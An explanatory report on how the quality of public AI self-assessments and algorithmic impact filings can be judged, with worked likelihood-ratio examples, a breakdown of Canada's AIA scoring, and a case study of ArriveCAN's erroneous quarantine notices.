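# What publicly filed AI self-assessments reveal about compliance quality

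## What is a public AI self-assessment, and how can its quality be tested?

An AI self-assessment is an organisation's judgement of the risks of an AI system it builds or uses, or of the system's compliance with a rule. It becomes a filing when the organisation submits the assessment or a summary of it to a regulator, or publishes either one under a rule or a public commitment. For example, a ministry makes a filing when it answers a questionnaire about its benefits software and posts the result online, and a company makes one when it releases a chatbot together with a report on the dangerous abilities it tested for. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a comparison of countries' AI policies, found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, the weakest result on any of its indicators.

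Many filings contain a risk rating, the level or category of risk that the self-assessment assigns to the system. Canada's federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) gives each system a level from I to IV, while other filings describe risks in prose without assigning a level. All filings depend on an earlier scope decision, in which the filer decides whether a rule covers its system and which part of the system to assess.

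Organizations have considerable discretion over whether a tool requires a filing. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for public records of government algorithms. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), requires central government bodies to have a record for any tool that talks directly to the public or has a "significant influence" on a decision with public effect, but the body that owns the tool judges what is significant. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the ways a tool can meet that test: the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human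 conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview can therefore decide that it has nothing to file.

The impact assessment comes from environmental law. *Assembling Accountability*, a comparison of impact assessments across several fields by the research institute Data & Society, traces it to a 1970 US statute that made builders estimate a project's effects on water, wildlife and neighbours. Privacy law borrowed the format, and Canada applied it to automated government decisions in 2019. A separate agency judges a developer's environmental assessment, but an agency that writes a privacy impact assessment declares its own work adequate, as *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues) points out. Model cards come from machine-learning research. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed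 that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended and unsuitable uses, test data, results for different demographic groups, ethical considerations and caveats. It did so because biases in face recognition and similar products had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. AI developers now publish much longer documents called model cards or system cards.

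### Who rates, who checks, and what follows

Countries differ widely in how much of a self-assessment they publish and who checks it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese and British registers and finds them nearly opposite. Chinese companies send regulators detailed security self-assessments before launch, and the public sees a summary. British public bodies publish the whole record, and no outside body verifies it. Canada falls between the two. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department responsible for a system completes and publishes the assessment, while the Treasury Board Secretariat, a central ministry, oversees compliance. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers from other public institutions, universities, civil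 society or outside firms.

California law places the clearest legal duty on AI companies. SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework, a policy that defines which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards they trigger. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of the risk assessments carried out under the framework.

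New York City and the European Union add an outside audit, in which a body other than the filer examines the system or platform. The audited party still picks the auditor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that auditors need no approval from the city, but they may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. European Union audit rules define the auditor of a large online platform as an organisation that the platform "has contracted". The European Commission's *QA audit reports under Digital Services Act* adds that platforms must publish reports on their risks and countermeasures at least once a year. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that if the auditor's opinion is not positive, the auditor makes recommendations and the European Commission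 requires the platform to respond to them in writing.

| Regime | Who rates | Who checks | What is public | What a bad rating triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIA | The department, by questionnaire | Peer reviewers from Level II upward; the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance | The final results | Stricter duties, including more human involvement in decisions |
| Other government registers (UK as example) | The public body, which describes its own tool | Nobody outside the body | The full record | Nothing |
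| China's algorithm filing | The provider, in a security self-assessment | The internet regulator, before launch | A short summary | Refusal of the filing number, without which launch is illegal |
| China's generative AI filing | The provider, with added test sets and keyword blocklists | The regulator's local offices, through consultation and testing | A short summary | Refusal, as for the algorithm filing |
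| Labs' model cards and safety reports (California's rules) | The developer, against thresholds it defines | No compulsory outside check; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | The framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions | The safeguards in the developer's own framework |
| New York City's hiring audits | An outside auditor, from selection rates by sex and race | The city department that enforces the law | A summary of the latest audit | No specific action under this law; discrimination law still applies |
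| EU platform audits | The platform, for its own systemic risks | An auditor under contract to the platform, yearly; the Commission receives the reports | Risk, countermeasure and audit reports | Countermeasures; recommendations if the audit opinion is not positive |

### Five meanings of compliance quality

A finding that compliance with such a regime is good or poor can mean five things. The crudest is existence, or whether the organisation produced the filing. Timeliness is whether the filing appeared while it could still affect a decision. California requires the report before or at a model's release, and Canada requires one AIA at the start of design and another before the system goes live. Completeness is the share of required questions that have an answer. Specificity is how far the answers describe this system and no other. Its opposite is boilerplate, text so general or reused that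 it would fit many systems unchanged. Accuracy is whether the answers are true and the risk rating matches the system's real risk.

Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others, because each is checked against different facts. Checking existence requires a list of the systems the rule covers, and checking timeliness requires the due date and the filing date. Completeness can be checked against the blank template. Specificity can be judged only by comparison with other filings, and accuracy only by comparison with evidence from outside the document, often years later. A filer can therefore submit a complete assessment on time without making any effort to be specific or accurate.

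A British police record shows that a filing can be early and specific but still lack an impact assessment. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces registered a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse before deploying it. The record names the data sources and 46 risk factors, so it is early and specific by the standards of most registers. But it contains only a promise of an impact assessment before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found that the assessment was still missing in 2025. They also found that the police had put the tool on hold, which they could learn only from other sources. The assessment may not be late, since it was due before deployment and the tool had not been deployed.

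Completeness and specificity separate just as easily. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) counts the filled fields in machine-readable component lists for models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and warns that a filled field may hold vague, outdated or uninformative content. A good specimen turned up in Europe. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the examples they could find. One document, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, has a question on whether public data went into training. The answer reads: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." The field is full, and the sentence would fit any product the company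 sells. (Microsoft did not label the document as its legal summary; the graders included it because its structure matched the official template.)

A complete assessment can still be inaccurate. Under Canada's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a fully completed questionnaire can produce a low impact level because the department lacked information. GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist*, an older checklist for Canadian peer reviewers, treats completeness and accuracy separately. Reviewers record whether the documentation supports the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all nineteen of the first European platform audits and found that the auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether the platform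 had documented a risk-assessment process and tied each risk to a countermeasure. A platform could pass those checks even if its assessment misjudged the risks.

A filing in which every number is correct can still miss the harm a system does to people. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish an impact, a quantity that an assessor measures, from the harm that people undergo. In Data & Society's example of hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm might be an unfair exclusion from a job. Face recognition can also deter people from joining a protest even when it works as designed, and error rates don't measure that harm.

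The independence runs in the other direction too. A two-line filing from an engineer who knows the system well may carry the right rating.

### Testing whether a rating carries information

One outcome proves very little about a rating. A system with a low rating may fail through bad luck, and one with a high rating may run for years without trouble. The test has to compare groups. Take the systems that went on to cause an incident, meaning a documented failure or harm after the assessment (or while there should have been one), and find what share of them had received a low rating. Then find the same share among the systems that stayed safe. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, a measure familiar from medical testing:

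likelihood ratio of a low rating = (share of unsafe systems with a low rating) ÷ (share of safe systems with a low rating)

The odds of an incident after seeing the rating equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the rating provides no evidence about whether an incident will occur. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more reassuring a low rating should be.

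Suppose that 100 systems are in use and 20 of them will cause a serious incident. Assessors give a low rating to 72 of the 80 safe systems (90%) and 16 of the 20 unsafe ones (80%). Of the 88 systems with a low rating, 16 will cause a serious incident, or about 18%. Without the ratings, the estimate would have been 20%. The likelihood ratio for a low rating is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89, and the rating lowers the estimated risk by only about two percentage points.

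Suppose the assessors catch more of the unsafe systems, so that only 30% of them, or six, get a low rating. The low group shrinks to 78 systems, and about 8% of them will fail. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. High ratings also become more informative, because 14 of the 22 systems with a high rating fail in this strong version, compared with 4 of 12 in the weak version.

The share of ratings that turned out right is a misleading measure here. The weak assessors were right about 76 of 100 systems (72 safe ones they rated low and 4 unsafe ones they rated high). An official who rated every system low without reading any files would have been right about 80. When incidents are uncommon, assessors can get most ratings right without knowing anything about the systems.

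For a scale with several levels, the same calculation can be done for each level, and if the scale is informative, the ratios rise from the bottom level to the top. The analyst also has to decide what the rating is supposed to predict. Canada's levels express how much a decision can affect people, so they should be compared with the severity of later harm, not just the number of faults. And the samples have to be large. In the weak example, 88% of all systems have a low rating, so if the ratings had nothing to do with safety, one would expect 17 or 18 of the 20 unsafe systems to have a low rating. The example has 16, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

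### Why the test is hard to run

The calculation needs a complete list of systems, each with a rating and an outcome. No regime in the table provides one.

The first missing piece of information is the number of systems that should have a filing. Without it, no one can calculate the share that do, and the organisations that would be at fault usually hold that information. In Britain, each body maps its own tools and identifies those in scope, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The British register held roughly eighty records by 2025, which would be respectable coverage if a hundred tools were in scope but poor coverage if four hundred were. The register doesn't show how many were. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a Dutch study in which more than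 half of municipalities had registered nothing. Some of them may have had nothing to register, so a list of municipalities can't show how many failed to file.

Even the numerator, the number of summaries published, can be hard to establish. The EU requires training-data summaries to appear in the same context as the model but does not specify a common location for them. Blankvoort and colleagues searched search engines, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports, and by January 2026 had found five documents, four of them with the right label. Failing to find a summary this way is good evidence that it is hard to find, but somewhat weaker evidence that it does not exist.

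Gaps in the list also distort the test of accuracy. The stronger assessors described earlier gave a low rating to six systems that later failed. If the owners of those six systems had decided that the rule did not cover them, the systems would have no ratings, and the remaining 72 low ratings would all be correct. The worst errors would be in the scope decisions, where the test would miss them.

Some incidents go unreported, and the law keeps some reported ones from the public. California's developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from the public records act. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Readers will be able to count incidents but not match them to the ratings that preceded them. Under-reporting has a limited effect on the likelihood ratio when it is equally common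 at every rating. If half of the incidents in the stronger example stay hidden, whatever the rating, the measured ratio moves only from 0.33 to 0.36. But a low rating may itself reduce the monitoring that would reveal a failure. If all 14 incidents among the systems with a high rating became public, but only one of the six among the others did, the apparent ratio would fall to about 0.07, making mediocre ratings look excellent.

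Safeguards have the opposite effect. A high rating is meant to trigger measures such as peer review, human oversight or a delayed release. Suppose these measures prevent 12 of the 14 incidents that the high-rated systems would have caused. Two of the 22 high-rated systems then fail, or 9%, compared with 8% of the low-rated systems. An analyst who saw only the outcomes would conclude that the ratings were meaningless, even though they had directed safeguards to the systems that needed them. To tell whether the ratings were meaningless or the safeguards worked, the analyst needs evidence of when the safeguards were introduced, what they blocked, and how similar systems fared without them. A claim of prevention also needs its own evidence because a filer could use it to excuse any high rating that wasn't followed by an incident.

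Finally, most case studies start from a scandal and work back to the paperwork. A sample of failed systems can supply the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the share of failed systems with a given rating, but not the denominator, which is the share of other systems with that rating. If 16 of 20 failed systems had a low rating, that figure would mean little without a comparison, since 88% of all systems had a low rating in the weak example above. Case studies can still show how an assessment went wrong, such as which question the department misread or which part of the system it left out. They cannot give the error rate of the ratings, because that also requires data on the systems nobody wrote about.

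### Measuring boilerplate

Specificity is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires little beyond the filings themselves. The usual techniques are text similarity, counts of empty fields, and hand coding.

To measure text similarity, a program splits each filing into overlapping runs of, for example, five words, then divides the number of distinct runs that two filings share by the number of distinct runs in the pair. Two filings with 200 distinct runs each, 150 of them in common, have 250 distinct runs between them and score 0.6. The analyst must first remove the wording of the form itself, or every pair will look copied. The method misses paraphrased copying, which any language model can now produce quickly. It also flags legitimate repetition. Two departments that bought the same product may have good reason to describe it in the same words, so a high score is best taken as a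 reason to read both filings.

Counting empty fields takes less effort but is cruder. It detects only missing answers, and it needs a rule for legitimate blanks. For example, a developer that used no synthetic data has nothing to enter in the section on synthetic data. Blankvoort and colleagues therefore score only the fields that apply. Peljto and colleagues report a recommendation that bodies document and justify any missing information instead of leaving fields empty, which would resolve the problem when the assessment is filled in.

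Hand coding means that people read the filings against a written list of criteria. Blankvoort and colleagues broke the EU template into 242 points and marked each as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), with heavier weights for the more important ones. The Phi-4 document scored 33% for transparency, while the best of the five, for the Swiss Apertus models, scored 93%. One of their criteria is correctness, which two readers can check only in part from the document alone. They can spot an answer in the wrong field, for instance, but they cannot tell whether the listed data is the data the developer used. A single overall grade can also hide a serious gap. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B earned a B+ for usefulness although its section on synthetic data scored zero on that measure.

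A standing doubt about this method is whether another reader would have given the same marks. Researchers usually test this by having two people code the same filings separately, then correcting their agreement for chance. If each coder calls 90% of filings specific, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Published studies of AI filings do not always report a corrected figure. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register, including what the entries left out. One of them drafted the codes, and the whole team settled disagreements by discussion. They calculated no agreement score, in line with guidance for that style of qualitative research. Blankvoort and colleagues recorded no disagreement, but their second reader worked with the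 first to verify marks already given, which is a weaker check than having two people score separately.

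## How does Canada calculate its risk ratings, and did they anticipate later failures?

Canadian departments publish each scored answer in an AIA with the points it earned, so anyone can recompute the score and find the answers that decided the level. Checking whether the level was right is harder, but the failure of ArriveCAN, the app that travellers to Canada had to use during the COVID-19 pandemic, allows a partial test.

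### From answers to a level

The questionnaire, as the Government of Canada described it in May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. The mitigation questions cover consultation and the steps the department has taken on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. Each option in a scored question is worth a fixed number of points. In the government's open-source code for the tool, the option's label includes its points, so choosing "item1-3" adds three.

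The tool adds up the points for the risk answers to get a raw impact score, with a maximum of 169. It then adds up the mitigation points, with a maximum of 77. If the department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score; otherwise, the score stays the same. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% upward.

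A department gets the full 15% deduction if it has at least 62 mitigation points, and no deduction otherwise. A system with a raw score of 48 has 28% of the maximum, which puts it in Level II, but the deduction lowers it to 24%, which is Level I. Systems with a raw percentage between 26 and about 29, or between 51 and about 59, can drop a level this way.

The score is a sum, so a severe impact does not produce a high level by itself. The 20 impact questions are worth at most 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for the data questions. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and 32 points from everything else would still be in Level II. Yet the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes the AIA compulsory, describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects. A department could make such decisions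 with a system rated Level II.

Under the rule, a department that doesn't know an answer chooses the lowest-scoring option. This can understate a system's risk, but on a mitigation question it only means the department gets no credit. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) softened the rule by adding an "unsure" option to some questions about training data, with a space for the reason.

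A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the questionnaire produced it. Secretariat staff have adjusted the scoring over the years (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Thirty points were 24% of the maximum in 2024 and are 18% now.

### What a higher level costs the department

The level determines which duties apply. The table follows the directive's 2023 text and the government's guide to peer review.

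| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, published before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus public documentation of the system | As Level III |
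| Explanation of decisions | General description online | Individual explanation with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human role | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

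Moving from Level I to Level II adds five duties, of which peer review takes the longest. The questionnaire takes at least 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, while the government suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review. A team with a launch date therefore has a good reason to prefer a score of 25%, which falls in Level I, to 26%, which falls in Level II.

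Departments can easily try out different answers in the online tool, which runs in the user's browser, displays the score and level, and sends no answers to the government. Its instructions invite departments to use it as many times as they need. Repeated use has a legitimate purpose, since departments must complete the assessment at the design stage and again before launch, but it would also let a team find the answer that keeps its system in Level I.

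Peer review is also the main check on the level itself. If the reviewer finds discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, the review should stop until the department has dealt with them. But when a department wrongly puts a system in Level I, it also removes the person whose job would have been to notice. (How well reviewers do this job when they are called in is a separate matter, and a later section covers it.)

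None of this, including a single score just under 25%, is evidence that departments manipulate their scores, though a cluster of published scores there would be a reason for suspicion.

### An employment insurance model just under the line

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for clearing a backlog in employment insurance, the federal benefit for people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 such tasks have come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the "no change" cases and send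 the others to officers. The model handles only terminated or dormant claims.

The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. At that time, the maximum was 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's 2024 description of the tool. The model's raw risk score of 30 is 23.8% of the maximum, which gives Level I. Its mitigation score of 29 is 63% of the maximum, below the 37 points needed for the deduction, so the raw score was not reduced. Of the 30 risk points, 18 came from the questions about data. The "risk profile" part added none, because the department answered no to all five of its scored questions, which cover matters such as public scrutiny, vulnerable clients and high stakes.

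Three more points would have put the model in Level II, since 33 is 26.2% of 126. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, used the same version of the assessment for a pair of work-permit tools. Its filing, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, shows how many points other answers would have added, because IRCC answered yes to several questions where the employment department had answered no.

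| Single answer changed to "yes" | Points added | New score | Share of 126 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project is under intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 | 33 | 26.2% | II |
| The stakes of the decisions are very high | 4 | 34 | 27.0% | II |
| The system's assessments require judgement or discretion | 4 | 34 | 27.0% | II |
| The users are in a different part of the organisation from the developers | 4 | 34 | 27.0% | II |
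| The system does something a person would not otherwise do | 2 | 32 | 25.4% | Between the published bands |

The department's answer on explainability is the most doubtful. It said the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, although random forests are usually considered among the harder models to interpret. It later said the system cannot produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations. The two questions about the algorithm were worth six points together. If each was worth three, answering "yes" to the question about difficulty would have meant Level II and a peer review.

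The department's answer on economic interests, "little to no impact", is also open to challenge. The department explained that the model correctly identifies 90% of claims with no change, and that in the worst case a claimant who is owed a higher benefit is classed as "no change". The 90% figure could mean two things. If 90% of the model's "no change" predictions are right, one in ten closed cases is wrong, and some of those claimants are paid less than they are owed. If the model finds 90% of the claims that truly need no change, readers cannot tell from the figure how many closed cases are wrong.

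There is still a decent case for Level I. The claims are old, and officers were not getting through the queue. Staff check a random sample of the "no change" cases by hand, and anyone who asks about their file gets a full recalculation. A reviewer might have accepted that argument, but the department did not really make it where the form called for it. It pasted the same passage, about a model that "aims to reduce the backlog of recalculation work items", into six answers. Three of them were meant to explain why the effects on rights and on equality would be small and why any effects would be brief and reversible. The department used another passage, about reducing the number of claims in the inventory, to explain why the effects on both people's health and ecosystems would be small.

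Two of the answers also contradict each other. Under risk, the department stated that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. Under mitigation, it stated that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which added one mitigation point. Correcting either answer would leave the model in Level I, with a raw score of 30 or 26, but the contradiction suggests that nobody compared the two halves of the form before publication.

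### A work-permit tool well inside Level II

IRCC's two tools sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. They use rules written by staff, with no machine learning. They can approve eligibility for routine applications, but they cannot refuse anyone or recommend refusal. An officer still screens every applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision.

The raw score is 52, or 41.3%, which gives Level II. The mitigation score of 35 is two points short of the threshold for a deduction, but the deduction would only have lowered the score to 44.2, or 35%, which is still Level II.

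Eight answers account for the 22-point gap between this filing and the employment insurance model. Three of them, worth eight points, cover facts a reviewer could check quickly: who developed the tools and who uses them, how sensitive the data is, and whether the tools analyse unstructured data such as free text. The other five, worth 14 points, depend more on judgement. They cover scrutiny, stakes, discretion, how long the effects last, and whether the tools do something people would not. If IRCC had answered those five as leniently as the employment department did, it would have scored 38, or 30%, and still been rated Level II. The employment insurance model's Level I rating was less secure, because it could have changed with stricter answers to the same questions.

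The scoring is surprisingly insensitive to high impact ratings. IRCC stated that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but chose "little to no impact" for rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, reasoning that the tools only approve people. Each of these answers added one point. The four options appear to be worth one to four points, which fits the published maximum of 42 for the impact questions. On that scale, choosing "very high impact" for all four areas that concern people would have added 12 points. The score would have risen to 64, or 50.8%, right at the boundary with Level III, so the tools still might not have reached the level that requires a human to make the final decision.

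IRCC's argument for low impact depends on how officers treat the applications that the tools do not approve. Officers receive a spreadsheet with the triage result for each application, and an officer might take the lack of an automatic approval as a warning sign. IRCC trains officers to ignore the result and describes it in the manual as an administrative grouping. It also monitors whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the tools. This would catch mistaken approvals, but it would not show whether officers have become harsher towards applications the tools did not approve.

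### ArriveCAN: 10,200 wrong quarantine instructions

Travellers used ArriveCAN to submit their trip details and vaccination status, and the app worked out whether each person was exempt from a 14-day quarantine. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) ran the app, while the Public Health Agency of Canada used its data to follow up on people in quarantine. The app's scope kept changing, and the changes listed by CBSA (2022) include proof of vaccination, new methods of transport and an advance declaration. CBSA put the cost of the app's releases at $8.8 million.

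The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) for ArriveCAN covers one function, the automated reading of a traveller's proof of vaccination. The Public Health Agency released it on 27 October 2021, according to the federal Open Government Portal. In testimony archived at openparliament.ca, law professor Matt Malone told a parliamentary committee that this was the only ArriveCAN assessment he knew of and that it came a year and a half after the app.

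The assessment rated the system Level II. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) includes part of the reasoning in its findings on a complaint about the app. The Public Health Agency had written that the impacts of ArriveCAN's outputs "aren't necessarily significant and can be considered reversible". It gave the example of a proof of vaccination that the software could not recognise. A border officer would then inspect the document and decide, so the effect of the mistake would be reversible and brief.

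On 28 June 2022 the border agency released version 3.0 of the app. The app stored a "quarantine_exempted" field for each traveller and normally set it to "true" for people with valid proof of vaccination. On Apple devices, the new version failed to calculate the field when a user selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it, so the field kept its default value of "false". That default was cautious for infection control, but it meant that vaccinated travellers were ordered to stay home.

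Border officers could not see the mistake because they worked in a separate program that did not display the field. That program assessed each traveller separately and correctly showed these travellers as vaccinated and exempt, so officers did not tell them to quarantine. Officers could overwrite the app's value only by changing something on the screen, and nothing there needed changing. After the travellers entered Canada, ArriveCAN sent them automatic messages telling them to quarantine and report on their health or risk a fine of up to $5,000. The Public Health Agency received the same wrong value, so its staff could mistake travellers who had not responded for people breaking quarantine and phone them.

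About 10,200 people received these instructions, roughly 0.5% of all submissions in the period. Before the release, the border agency had run more than 1,800 test cases for the new version and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. None caught the error. Afterwards, the agency added 100 regression tests for the save function, automated some of the testing and hired or assigned more testers.

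The agency says it found the error on 14 July, 16 days after the release, through complaints from travellers. It released a fix by 20 July, and an email went to the affected travellers on 26 July. But the agency had encountered the problem before the release. Since at least 27 April, its contact page had included a form for fully vaccinated people who were receiving quarantine notices. Since May, phone agents had been telling these callers to ignore the messages and explain their situation when the public health officer called.

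The Commissioner found that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act, which requires institutions to take all reasonable steps to keep the personal information they use in decisions accurate. The Commissioner reached this finding because the agency had not tested rigorously enough for the errors that would hurt people most, its human review did not control the final outcome, and the agency corrected the problem too slowly.

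The agency disagreed, arguing that no tester can find every error before a release and that reasonable care does not mean perfection. It also said that the emergency had led to 177 further releases in two and a half years, under constantly changing rules, and had forced compromises on normal testing. The Commissioner accepted that testing cannot be perfect, but replied that saving a form and returning to it is not obviously rare. The Commissioner gave the emergency little weight because the error came more than two years into the pandemic and was not caused by an urgent rule change. That seems right for the testing, and the argument about delay is even stronger, because the agency already had a form and a phone script for this complaint.

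The Commissioner also recommended correcting the false values in the stored data. The agency refused in February 2023, saying that the border measures had ended, it no longer used the information, the records would expire after two years, and the travellers had already heard of the mistake. On 30 May, the day the Commissioner's special report went before Parliament, the agency announced that it had corrected the values.

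### Was the rating wrong, or the scope?

The assessment may well have been accurate for the function it covered. The failure did not involve reading vaccination documents, and the process provided for an officer to inspect those the software could not verify. But the Public Health Agency had drawn a conclusion about ArriveCAN's outputs in general, and both of its reassurances failed in June 2022.

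The first was that a person would correct the app's mistakes, which assumed that the officer was the last step. But the app acted again after the officer had finished, using a value the officer had never seen. The Commissioner's remedy is a design rule that allows an adverse consequence only if an identifiable person has taken a positive action to cause it. An assessor who had traced the exemption field from the app to the officer's screen and then to the notification would have seen that ArriveCAN did not meet this rule.

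The second reassurance was that the effects would be reversible and brief. A traveller who arrived on 28 June and obeyed the message would have finished 14 days of quarantine on 12 July, before the agency had found the error. Anyone who arrived in those first two weeks could have served the full period before the first correction email. Correcting the instruction could not undo the days already spent at home. The number of people who obeyed is unknown, and those who phoned for help were told to disregard the messages.

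However, better answers might not have changed the level. On the later 126-point scale, changing the answers on reversibility, duration and rights from the mildest option to the most severe would add about nine points, or seven percentage points, and Level II spans about 25 percentage points. The 2021 version may have used other weights. The directive associates Level II with moderate impacts that are likely reversible and short-term, and a few weeks of wrongful quarantine notices is not far from that, at least for people who ignored the notices.

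The assessment's scope did more damage than its risk level. Level III would have required a human to make the final decision, and the border agency could have sincerely replied that its officers already did. A higher rating would have helped only if it had led someone to examine how the officer's decision reached the notification system, and the assessment would have had to cover that system.

The division of work between the two agencies may have contributed. The Public Health Agency filed the assessment, while the border agency controlled the app and its releases. The Public Health Agency relied on a safeguard in software and procedures that the border agency operated.

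A later assessment could have corrected the scope. The directive requires an update whenever a system's functionality or scope changes, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new and updated AIA after significant modifications. Malone told the committee that ArriveCAN had changed significantly many times without a new AIA, and blamed the glitch on the June update, which brought the advance declaration to Apple devices. The border agency had called that addition a change in scope. The agency could argue that a customs declaration is not an automated decision. It could also fairly argue that nobody could reassess an app after each of 177 releases, but that does not excuse failing to update the assessment after the few major additions that the agency itself singled out.

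An assessment could have examined the effect of a wrong exemption value, whatever its cause, even though no questionnaire could have predicted a bug in the save function. The border agency had evidently thought about this by April 2022, since it put the problem on its contact form, but the public record of the system's risks did not include it.

The 2025 revision of the questionnaire includes a question about the impact on individuals "wrongfully included or overlooked by the system" and another about whether clients, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised problems with the existing service. For ArriveCAN, an honest answer to either would have brought up the quarantine notices, provided that the department was assessing the whole app. For the employment insurance model, the first question would have required the department to rate the impact on claimants who never receive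 their higher benefit, a harm it mentioned only in passing.

### One failure cannot give an error rate

ArriveCAN is a single case, and it drew attention only because the system failed. If a sample contains only one failed system and that system was rated Level II, the 95% confidence interval for the share of failing systems with that rating runs from about 3% to 100%.

A proper estimate of how well the ratings anticipated failures would have to start from every published AIA and check for later problems with each system. Good candidates on the Open Government Portal include a system that triages visa applications from abroad and an AI assistant for a backlog of government pay cases. Court rulings would be hard to use as a measure because a judge who overturns a visa refusal decides that the officer acted unreasonably or unfairly, which bears on the tool's rating only if someone can trace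 the error to the tool. Complaints and audits have a similar weakness, since few investigators go back to the AIA as the Privacy Commissioner did.

The departments may already hold better evidence. The employment department checks a random sample of the claims its model would leave unchanged, and IRCC compares its tools' approvals with officers' own decisions. The employment department could use its sample to count how many closed claims should have led to a higher payment, and how much money each claimant lost. It would then know whether "little to no impact" was the right answer, without waiting for a lawsuit.

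## How often do governments skip assessments or fill them in thinly?

By August 2025, Canada's federal departments had published at least 25 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. Three months later, the government listed 409 AI systems in a public register. Many of those systems probably never needed an assessment, and the register does not show which ones did, so the difference does not prove widespread non-compliance or allow a rate of missing filings to be calculated. The evidence can still be used to test officials' explanations for the low count and to identify what the published entries leave out.

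### From one assessment to at least 25

The directive that makes AIAs compulsory took effect in April 2019. For some time, the only published AIA came from the Treasury Board, which had issued the directive, according to a Globe and Mail report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The count had reached five by the directive's third review in 2022, which Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Treasury Board Secretariat wrote up in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. That consultation paper gives their team's position, not the government's official view.

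The World Privacy Forum counted 22 assessments in August 2024. Departments have since published at least three more on the Open Government Portal. The border agency filed one for its Remote Reporting program in November 2024, the employment department filed one on employer inspections in June 2025, and the immigration department (IRCC) filed one on face recognition for passports in August 2025.

IRCC dominates the list. Nearly half of the published AIAs cover its systems, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

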